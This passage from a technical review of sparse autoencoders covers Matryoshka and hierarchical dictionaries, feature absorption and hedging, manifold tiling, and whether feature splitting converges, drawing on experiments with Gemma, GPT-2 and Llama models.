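‖x − x̂⁽¹⁾‖² + ‖x − x̂⁽²⁾‖² + … + ‖x − x̂⁽ⁿ⁾‖²

Versions with an L1 penalty add it for each prefix, while versions with BatchTopK don't need one. A latent in the first prefix affects every term in the sum, and a latent near the end of the dictionary affects only the last term.

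The earlier absorption example shows what this changes. The activation is p + c on the word "short" and p on other words that start with S. Suppose the dictionary has two latents and the prefixes have sizes 1 and 2. On "short", the squared errors are:

| Dictionary | First latent alone | Both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: one latent for p, one for c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed: the first latent is silent on "short" | 2 | 0 | 2 |

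An ordinary SAE measures reconstruction error only with both latents together. That error is zero with or without absorption, so even a tiny sparsity penalty favours absorption. The nested loss also measures the error when the first latent reconstructs alone. Absorption increases this error because the first latent is inactive and the second can't compensate, though a high enough sparsity penalty can still outweigh the increase. With an L1 penalty on both prefixes and these strengths, the sparsity penalty on "short" totals 3λ for the clean pair and 1.41λ for the absorbed pair, so the clean pair has the lower loss only if λ is below about 0.63.

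The protection also requires a prefix that includes the parent latent but not the child latent. Without one, every term in the loss includes both or neither, and the child can absorb the parent's cases as easily as in an ordinary SAE.

### From a toy tree to Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on 20 artificial features arranged in a tree, where a child could be present only if its parent was. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each, drawing the Matryoshka SAE's prefix sizes at random for every batch. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, but in the Matryoshka SAE the parent latents kept firing when a child feature was present, and the latents' directions matched the true features with small errors.

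On the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a latent for female words that still fired on "Lily" and "Sue", alongside separate latents for those names. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the latent for female words had developed holes.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Bussmann and colleagues compared these SAEs with six other kinds, using the same training data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

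| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The two SAEs reconstruct the same activations with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. The difference in absorption must therefore come from the training objective, and most of the absorption in the BatchTopK SAE was avoidable.

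The nested SAE's reconstructions were slightly worse than the BatchTopK SAE's, and it took about 50% longer to train. The reconstruction gap may matter little in practice, because when Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model at higher L0s, the model's predictions were about as good with either SAE.

Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than all six alternatives on a test of whether deleting the latents for one category damages only that category's classifier. On 35 classification tasks that allow only one latent each, they did best when L0 was low. Their latents were about as easy to describe in words as those of BatchTopK SAEs.

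As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 latents to 16,000 and 65,000, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while the other kinds often got worse. The meta-SAE comparison described earlier shows the same contrast. Bussmann and colleagues matched each prefix of one Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size and sparsity. The Matryoshka latents still shared substantial structure, but the amount stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew.

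Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage in a test on small networks trained only on chess or Othello games. Researchers sometimes evaluate SAEs on such networks because the state of the board gives them a list of properties that the network ought to represent. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these properties about as well as other SAEs at low L0, and slightly less well at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that a high L0 is unrealistic for such a small network. Properties like which piece is on which square may also have little hierarchy for nesting to preserve. Still, the large gains on Gemma come from tests with only a handful of labelled concepts, so they don't show that the dictionary as a whole is closer to the network's features.

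According to *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, nevertheless uses a Matryoshka loss in dictionaries of up to about 262,000 latents.

### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

Nesting relies on small dictionaries learning clean general concepts, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that they usually don't. A dictionary that has a latent for one feature but no room for a correlated one can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of the missing feature into that latent.

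Suppose a dictionary has a single latent for words that start with S, and "short" makes up 20% of those words. If the latent points exactly along p, it misses c on every "short", and the average squared error is 0.20. Tilting it towards c makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the other words but much better on "short". The best direction, ignoring the offset, has 0.24 times as much c as p and reduces the error to 0.15. The latent that reconstructs best therefore does not match the network's feature.

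Chanin and colleagues trained such one-latent SAEs on two artificial features. With the proportions in this example, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, in both its encoder and its decoder. The outcome depended on how the two features were related:

| Relation between the features | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independent | The first feature |
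| The second occurs only with the first | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | The first plus some of the second, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | The first minus some of the second |

A higher L1 penalty doesn't help in the hierarchical case, because mixing in the child never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. Adding a second latent solves the problem for features that are merely correlated, positively or negatively, but for a parent and child it replaces hedging with absorption. Absorption comes from sparsity pressure and gets worse as a dictionary grows, while hedging comes from reconstruction error and gets worse as it shrinks. Changing the dictionary's width therefore can't avoid both.

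To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. They measured hedging as the size of this shift minus the shift along 64 random directions.

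They applied it to SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was much greater in the small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was above zero at every size. L0 affected it much less than width did.

In one case, they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to stylesheets. Since "rel" is also used for other kinds of links, its latent looks like a parent that had included part of the stylesheet direction before the child latent was added.

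If hedging is this common, a broad latent in a small dictionary may be a blend that the network doesn't represent as a single feature, rather than a feature that a larger dictionary breaks up. That makes Bricken and colleagues' picture of small dictionaries as summaries of larger ones less reassuring.

### Hedging inside a nested dictionary

The first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE is a small SAE, so it hedges too. *HiPACE* (2026) faces the same problem in a theoretical argument about a first prefix with one latent. The average activation contains the children as well as the parent, so the argument requires an extra assumption to show that the latent points at the parent.

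The effects spread to the rest of the dictionary. *SAE++* (2026) models each prefix as a space of directions that contains the spaces of all earlier prefixes, so a distorted early direction is part of every later prefix. In the earlier punctuation example, the best single latent points along

punctuation + (comma + full stop + question mark)/3

If this latent fires on a comma, the later latents have to add two thirds of the "comma" direction and subtract one third each of the "full stop" and "question mark" directions. The three specific latents then have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with one another, although the network's directions for the three marks are perpendicular.

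*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports a similar distortion in an experiment with 20 artificial concepts, nine of which were children of other concepts. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, as intended, but it gave siblings directions that partly opposed one another. Ordinary SAEs preserved the relations between siblings but absorbed the parents.

Chanin and colleagues propose balancing the two effects. Absorption removes some of the child from the parent latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so in principle they can cancel. They multiply the error of each prefix by a weight βₖ:

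β₁‖x − x̂⁽¹⁾‖² + β₂‖x − x̂⁽²⁾‖² + … + βₙ‖x − x̂⁽ⁿ⁾‖²

This is the usual Matryoshka SAE when all weights equal 1, and an ordinary SAE when every weight except the last is zero. They tested it on one parent feature with three equally common child features. The first prefix contained one latent, and training started from the correct solution. Ordinary training produced absorption, training the first latent entirely on its own produced hedging, and a weight of 0.25 on the first prefix left the dictionary nearly perfect.

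That success depended on the children being equally common. When they occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise weight, 0.17, the parent latent still included a little of the most common child and absorbed a little of the rarest. Balancing therefore offsets two errors against each other for a typical child, and the right weight depends on frequencies that a researcher studying a real model wouldn't know in advance.

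On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used prefixes from 128 to 32,768 latents and gave each prefix a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75, which leaves the smallest prefix with about a third of the largest one's weight, kept absorption low and gave better results than equal weights on most of their measures, including feature splitting and finding concepts with a single latent. Higher weights worked better on one test, which removes a misleading association such as that between nurses and women. But 0.75 worked better on another test that was supposed to measure much the same thing, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain the disagreement.

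Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights but preferred equal ones, because weighting each prefix by the number of latents it adds made absorption worse. The two findings are compatible if the team used its standard five prefixes, since this rule would give the smallest prefix only a seventeenth of the largest one's weight. Reducing the weight on small prefixes modestly may help, even though reducing it that much mostly restores an ordinary SAE.

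The usual way to revive dead latents is to train them on the full dictionary's reconstruction error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports better results on artificial data from using each prefix's own error instead, because the first prefix has a much larger error than the full dictionary.

### Other ways to build a hierarchy

Matryoshka SAEs put latents into levels but don't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Three other designs differ in what the researcher fixes in advance.

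*From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes an SAE without fixed levels. Its encoder uses an older algorithm called matching pursuit, which picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. Each remainder is perpendicular to the direction just subtracted, which encourages perpendicular directions for parents and children. In the experiment with 20 concepts, this was the only SAE that recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, although it too failed when the siblings were very similar.

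The result did not carry over to a language model when Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tested matching pursuit on GPT-2 small in *Tree SAE*. Matching pursuit reconstructed activations better than any other SAE they tried, but did significantly worse than even an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting. This may be partly because it chooses the best match first. On "short", a latent for p + c matches the activation perfectly and explains all of it in one step, while a clean latent for p matches only part of it.

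Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build two levels into the SAE. Each general latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents, which runs only when the general latent is active and uses at most one sublatent at a time. The model therefore always represents "corgi" as "dog" plus an adjustment. The general latents are also trained to reconstruct the activation on their own, with a loss weight of 0.1.

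On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE and had less first-letter absorption. One general latent responds to marriage, with sublatents for divorce, engagement and weddings. The latents also depended less on language. Muchane and colleagues translated English text into French and compared the eight strongest latents for each version. On average, 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. But every concept has to fit two levels, and a sublatent can have only one parent.

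Cao and colleagues allow more levels and learn each latent's parent during training. In their Tree SAE, a latent can fire only if its parent does, and the SAE is trained to reconstruct its input from the first level alone, from the first two levels, and so on. Latents that never fire are moved to parents that are often active or whose inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs performed similarly on absorption and splitting, and both did much better than a TopK SAE.

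| Design | Fixed by the researcher | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | The prefix sizes and their weights | Which latents fall in which prefix |
| Matching pursuit | The dictionary size and the maximum number of steps | The latents, whose order varies with the input |
| Muchane and colleagues | Two levels and the number of sublatents per parent | What each parent and its sublatents represent |
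| Tree SAE | The number of levels and the size of each | The parent of each latent |

Cao and colleagues also found a problem with the usual test for identifying parents in other dictionaries, which checks whether the supposed parent fires whenever the child does. By this test, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fired weakly on those words. Another latent, which had no clear meaning and fired on 20% of all tokens, counted as the parent of most latents they could interpret.

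They therefore add a second requirement. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and both latents' decoder directions must be among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe's direction. Substantially more pairs met both requirements in Tree SAEs than in the other SAEs. Of the four versions of masked cosine similarity that Cao and colleagues tried for finding parents, the one Bussmann and colleagues had used for their story-model trees had the lowest share of valid pairs. Some of the splits in such trees may therefore link unrelated latents.

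### Do the levels depend on the chosen prefixes?

Nesting lets a general latent and its specific versions exist side by side, but it doesn't establish that any one level is the right one. These experiments use prefix sizes chosen for convenience. Bussmann and colleagues roughly double the dictionary size at each step, and Cao and colleagues use multiples of 768, the number of dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations.

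The levels also partly sort latents by how often they fire. In a four-level Matryoshka SAE that Cao and colleagues trained with an L0 of 32, the first 1,536 latents were about 6% of the dictionary but accounted for almost 21 of the 32 latents active on an average token, while the last 10,752 accounted for fewer than three. A small prefix reduces its error most by capturing whatever is common and strong in the activations. This need not be abstract, so a latent for the word "the" could appear early in the dictionary as easily as one for punctuation in general.

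Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with three, five and ten prefixes on Gemma 2 2B, all with about 65,000 latents. Reconstructions from the SAE with three prefixes preserved the model's predictions better than those from the SAE with five, but absorption was worse. Using ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly, but the reconstructions preserved the predictions much less well and the latents were much harder to describe. They conclude that the exact number isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise.

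They also tried drawing the prefix sizes at random during training, with about 16,000 latents. This should protect more parent latents, since over many batches a boundary will fall between almost any two latents. The scores were about the same as with fixed sizes or slightly worse. These comparisons show that benchmark scores change little with different prefixes, but they don't test whether the SAEs learn the same latents, or whether a concept in the first level of one SAE would be in the first level of another.

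Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. They looked for a stable core by retraining a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B seven times. After each run, they estimated how much each latent in the smallest prefix affected the model's prediction loss. They kept the smallest group that accounted for 90% of the total estimated effect and used it to start the next run. The groups selected in the last two rounds had 197 latents in common.

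This is limited evidence of stability, because each run started with the selected latents' encoder directions and kept them fixed. It shows that these latents remain useful when the rest of the dictionary is retrained from scratch, but not that a new SAE would learn them on its own, let alone with different prefixes.

Ordered SAEs avoid choosing prefix sizes by treating every position in the dictionary as the end of a prefix. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, report that this can make latents more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70m. Training still requires a choice of how to weight the errors of the different prefixes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), which applies the method to protein models, describes weights that decrease steadily from the first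 prefix to the last. Wang and colleagues also prove that the method determines the order of the latents, but the proof assumes that the set of latents is already unique.

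## Whether splitting ever stops

A Matryoshka SAE keeps general latents alongside specific ones, but it does not limit how specific the latents can become. If a larger dictionary could always divide them further, no dictionary size would give a final set of latents. This might happen for two main reasons. With enough latents, the training objective favours a separate latent for every input. Some features also vary continuously, so a dictionary can divide them ever more finely.

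### One latent per data point

Fusing "blue" and "square" into one latent lowers the L1 penalty on blue squares. Dorrell takes this reasoning to its limit, using a 2008 result by Bach and colleagues. If latents are plentiful, a new latent aligned with a data point can replace any two that fire on it, with the same reconstruction and a lower penalty. Repeating this for every data point can end with a separate latent for each one, and no dictionary of any size has a lower loss than the best dictionary of this kind.

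Such a dictionary would explain very little. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) considers a similar extreme for a task in which GPT-2 small must predict which of two people's names should end a sentence. If every combination of names and word order had its own latent, each latent would be perfectly precise but would miss most of the cases in which a given name appears. Changing one name would also mean replacing the whole description.

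No actual SAE is close to this limit. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens, about 3,000 for each latent in their largest dictionary. Dorrell also shows that training has no bad local optima if a dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points. For 300 million tokens, that is about 45 quadrillion latents, and Dorrell calls this setting unrealistic. The limit shows the direction in which the objective moves dictionaries as they grow, but it doesn't describe dictionaries of practical size.

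### When fewer latents are enough

Some datasets need far fewer latents than data points. Let r be a point's distance from the SAE's learned offset, and suppose that a latent points exactly at it. Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ times the sum of the strengths, so the best strength f for this latent minimises

(r − f)² + 2λf

The solution is f = r − λ, or zero if r is less than λ. This allows two savings:

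- Points within a distance λ of the offset need no latent at all.
- Points on the same ray from the offset can share a latent, which fires more strongly on the more distant ones.

The smallest optimal dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray needed to reach all the points more than λ from the offset. In one test, Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in a plane. Only four latents ever fired, one for each arm.

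Data on a single line need at most two latents, because only two rays start at any point on the line. If λ is small and the feature is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum is a pair of latents with opposite directions. This fits an earlier finding that SAEs for Gemma 2 contain such pairs among their most frequently active latents.

There is also a simple test of whether another latent would help. Suppose that a dictionary leaves a residual of length e on one data point. A new latent that points along the residual and fires on that point with a small strength ε changes the loss by approximately

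−2εe + 2λε

This is an improvement only if e is greater than λ. Dorrell shows that if a dictionary is at a local optimum and leaves no residual longer than λ, no wider dictionary can do better.

The test is hard to pass. If the only latent active on a point misses its direction by an angle θ, the residual has length

√(λ² + r² sin²θ)

which exceeds λ for any angle other than zero. Beyond the distance λ, then, splitting stops completely only if the data lie on a limited number of rays. Activations that combine several features in varying proportions do not, since a blue square with slightly more "blue" lies on a different ray. The gains may still become too small for training to find long before they reach zero.

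### A random dictionary that beats the right one

Giving every data point its own latent resembles overfitting, but more data may not fix it, because the objective can favour too many latents even with unlimited data. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* constructs an example, which Shi and colleagues discuss in their survey, where the data form two equally common, spherical Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. The process that generates the data has only two features, one for each cloud.

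A dictionary of 1,000 latents built at random, without using any samples, has a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight tested up to about 7.

The likely reason is that two latents can indicate which cloud a point belongs to but not where in the cloud it lies. In 100 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.3 with a point's displacement from the centre. A latent with that direction can remove about a tenth of the squared displacement, which lowers the total loss if the penalty is low enough.

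Shi and colleagues conclude that splitting features can improve the objective even when the features have no finer structure. The example compares constructed dictionaries, so it doesn't show that training would produce the larger one. It also relies on knowing that the scatter within each cloud is noise, which can't be determined from the activations alone.

The same work found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. The network needs to represent which of the two names came first, a property with only two values. SAEs spread it over at least ten latents, most of which fired on separate small groups of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the network.

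Adding latents doesn't guarantee that missing features will appear either. At one point in the network, SAEs had a latent for almost every name that could complete the sentence, but never for more than 22 of the 216 possible names of the other person. Even 8,192 latents weren't enough, although the researchers' own labelled dictionary needed only about 500 entries. The missing names had somewhat weaker directions in the activations. When the researchers weakened the directions of the other names, SAEs found more of the missing ones.

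### Tiling a circle

The other reason for endless splitting is that some features, called feature manifolds, vary continuously. For example, language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a ring. Two coordinates are enough to locate any point on a circle, but each point lies in a different direction from the centre, so a dictionary with one latent per direction would need infinitely many latents.

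Suppose that n latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and that the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly. The average L1 cost is then

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Latents | Share of the circle on which each fires | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1/12 | 1.006 |

The loss approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a larger dictionary can always lower it slightly by covering the circle with narrower latents, which is called tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed tiling in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept improving until the SAEs had dozens of latents.

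The circle's shape gives no reason to use eight tiles rather than nine, or to place them in one position rather than another. Rotating all eight latents by ten degrees gives an equally good dictionary. The individual tiles are therefore poor candidates for canonical units, although Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds are compatible with atomic features.

### How manifolds could use up a dictionary

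Michaud and colleagues worry that tiling, besides adding detail to a few features, could leave rarer ones without any latents. To study this, they adapt Brill's (2024) model of how neural networks divide their capacity among different parts of their data.

They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. The total loss is then

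p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it occurs. The numbers nᵢ add up to the dictionary size N.

If every feature is either on or off, the first latent for a feature removes all of its reconstruction error, and a second leaves the error unchanged. The best dictionary of N latents then gives one latent to each of the N most common features. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries represent rarer concepts.

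For a manifold, each additional latent can reduce the loss a little more. Michaud and colleagues suppose that Lᵢ is proportional to n^(−β) and that the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A small β means that the loss falls slowly as latents are added, and a large α means that frequencies drop quickly from common features to rare ones. In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss equally wherever it went, which gives

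nᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If α is less than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N.
- If β is less than α, a fixed group of common manifolds takes most of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features.

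A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off. With α at 0.5 and β much smaller, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents represented the manifold.

Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the model predicts a smooth power law in both. The frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't distinguish them either. It fell roughly in proportion to the number of live latents, which the model predicts whenever the smaller of α and β is close to zero, regardless of which is smaller.

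### Which case applies to real SAEs

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether splitting ever stops, because nobody knows the true frequencies of a network's features or the shapes of its manifolds. Their evidence on β, the exponent that describes how fast loss falls as latents are added to a manifold, comes from artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 latents, with β at about 0.05.

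When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Real features also vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against the harmful case.

The plateau is probably due to a limit of the encoder, since narrower tiles would still reduce the L1 penalty at every distance from the centre. A ReLU latent fires when the activation extends far enough along its encoder direction. A high threshold picks out a narrow arc if all the points are equally far from the centre, but if their distances vary, a threshold that gives a narrow arc for nearby points gives a wide one for distant points. Michaud and colleagues found the same plateau with JumpReLU, which also uses a fixed threshold for each latent. A TopK SAE instead keeps only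 the k largest latent activations, which could select the same arc at any distance, so the plateau may not occur there.

To estimate α, they measured how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope SAEs. Ranked from most to least frequent, the firing rates fell with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α about −0.26 and −0.43, which would favour the harmless case. Both readings are uncertain, because splitting and absorption change how often latents fire. A second method, which they call highly speculative, uses scaling laws for language models and gives values from 0.07 to 0.34.

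They also checked whether real SAEs contain many latents with nearly identical decoder directions, as they would if their latents finely tiled a curve. In Gemma Scope, few latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. They examined these latents in one SAE, and the neighbours were all dead. An SAE for the image classifier Inception v1 had many more close pairs, but these could just be duplicates.

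This check is more informative about curves than about higher-dimensional manifolds. For example, 10,000 latents scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions would typically each have a cosine of only about 0.94 with their nearest neighbour.

### Tiling in Llama 3.1 8B

More direct evidence comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which looked for manifolds in a trained language model, Llama 3.1 8B. For sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, year, colour or day of the week, the model's activations formed smooth, low-dimensional shapes. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" also changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

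An SAE could represent a manifold compactly, with a small group of latents that together span the space around it. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture and contrast it with two kinds of tiling. In shattering, different latents represent separate regions of the manifold. In dilution, many overlapping latents represent it jointly, and no small group is sufficient. On artificial manifolds, TopK SAEs moved from shattering through capture to dilution as the number of active latents (L0) rose, so the result depends on L0 as well as dictionary size.

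Five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, were trained on Llama's activations, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times as wide as the activations. Each manifold was then reconstructed from a growing set of its most useful latents. The reconstruction kept improving even when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. On the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

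Some familiar splits may therefore be tilings. In GPT-2 small, a single weekday latent split into latents for individual days, and the weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the day latents' directions. One would expect this if the days form a ring and the broad latent points at its centre. But a week has only seven days, so this kind of splitting could stop once each day has its own latent.

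Bhalla and colleagues show that SAEs use more latents than a manifold needs, but they don't show that the number keeps growing with the dictionary. They suggest that tiling also helps explain why SAEs trained from different starting points learn different latents, since many tilings of a manifold are equally good.

Tiling also makes latents harder to compare. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents for each of three manifolds and tested several ways of grouping them. Decoder cosine failed to separate the manifolds, while measures based on which latents fire together did much better. The test covered only nine latents, but it suggests that stitching, which sorts latents by decoder cosine, could treat parts of one manifold as unrelated.

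### Dictionaries made of blocks

If tiling happens because each latent has only one direction, larger units might prevent it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace latents with blocks of several directions. If block g has directions d₁ to d_b with strengths z₁ to z_b, it contributes

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_b d_b

The strengths can be negative. In the simplest version, the k blocks with the largest overall strength, √(z₁² + … + z_b²), stay active on each input. A block can represent a whole circle. Its overall strength indicates that the feature is present, and the individual values of z give the position on the circle. Rotating the directions within a block changes nothing, so the unit is the space they span rather than any one direction.

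Fel and colleagues first tested this on artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. A single block recovered 93–97% of the variance of the matching shape on average, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The data fit the assumptions behind blocks, and the scoring also favors them, because a single latent cannot trace a circle however well it is trained.

A comparison on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, measures the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because the description only has to specify which blocks are active. Identifying 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. But larger blocks need more bits to specify the strengths of their directions. At every dictionary size tested, descriptions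 were shortest with about two to four directions per block. Even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average.

Fel and colleagues also re-examined a well-known group of neurons in Inception v1 that respond to curves at different angles. An SAE divides the angles among many latents, but a single block covered all 360 degrees. They conclude that the many SAE latents are an artefact of the method and not a property of the network. The block does show that the activations can be described without dividing the angles. But the network's own neurons also divide them, so the division may still matter to later layers.

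Researchers who use blocks must still choose how many to include, how many can be active and how large each one is. Reconstruction improved with every increase in any of these. In a wide dictionary, several small blocks could cover what one larger block covers in a narrow dictionary. Fel and colleagues did not test whether blocks split as the dictionary grows.

### A plateau in a small network

The best case that splitting can stop comes from a much simpler network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, an analogy that goes back to a 1967 paper by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. A finer ruler follows more bends and gives a greater length, potentially without limit. Larger dictionaries might likewise find ever more features.

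They tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three tasks. In each task, the network had to compute whether an odd number of four particular bits were 1, so only 48 combinations of task and relevant bit values affect the answer. They trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times the number of neurons, and varied the weight of the L1 penalty.

Instead of counting latents directly, they calculated an effective number of features:

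F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activation. If 100 latents are equally active, F is 100, and it is lower if a few of them dominate. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, for example, about 21,000 latents fired but F was only 5,600.

| Penalty weight | What happened to F as the dictionary grew |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | It kept growing at every size tested |
| 0.1 or more | It levelled off |
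| 10 | The penalty suppressed the features entirely |

Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that F measures the network's own structure, and they attribute the growth under a weak penalty to feature splitting. The plateau is evidence that a larger dictionary need not keep dividing its main latents. If a latent carrying 10% of the activation were split into ten equal parts, F would rise by about 26%. However, splits among rarely active latents would barely change F, so the number of latents could still be growing.

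The plateau also depends on the penalty. In Dorrell's analysis, a higher penalty leaves more activations without any latent, which limits the useful size of a dictionary regardless of what the network represents. If F settled at the same value across a wide range of penalties, that would be stronger evidence of a natural number of features. Bereska and colleagues caution that absolute counts vary with dictionary size and recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. Because the tasks involve only discrete bits, the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs would stop tiling a continuous feature.

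## The case that larger dictionaries converge on a fixed set

Bereska and colleagues found their plateau in a small network with three artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries for large models also converge, finding more and more of one fixed set of atomic features as they grow, beginning with the most common. Feature splitting would then be a stage on the way to that set. Their October 2026 paper derives this claim from a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, with computer-checked proofs, and tests it on two large models. No published reply seems to have appeared by early December.

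### One postulate and a uniqueness theorem

The theory takes the weighted sum in the linear representation hypothesis to be exact, with M atomic directions a₁ to a_M. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also be well separated, which means that for some fixed number γ between 0 and 1,

‖v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_M a_M‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of coefficients v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This guarantees that the activation determines the strengths. If two descriptions of the same activation each use K atoms, they differ in at most 2K places. Their difference adds up to zero, so the condition forces it to be zero everywhere.

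The condition excludes some arrangements that networks are known to learn. It fails for the toy network of Elhage and colleagues that stored its features in opposite pairs, because two opposite directions add up to zero. If K is at least 2, it also rules out any dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" together, because the last is a weighted sum of the other two.

The uniqueness theorem shows that any smaller exact dictionary needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs, and that any finite exact dictionary needs at least K on some inputs. Both results cover only well-separated dictionaries, and they require any K atoms to occur together in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all.

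For almost every choice of atomic directions, the cost of a smaller dictionary is much higher. If M′ is its size and d the number of dimensions, the number of latents it needs on some inputs is at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

With 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the atoms would therefore require more than 300 active latents.

Peng and colleagues point out that such a strong conclusion might lead someone to doubt the postulate, since actual SAEs differ so much from one another. They need a further result to explain why SAEs would differ even if atoms exist.

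### Common atoms first

That result, which they call the recovery principle, is about dictionaries with fewer latents than there are atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

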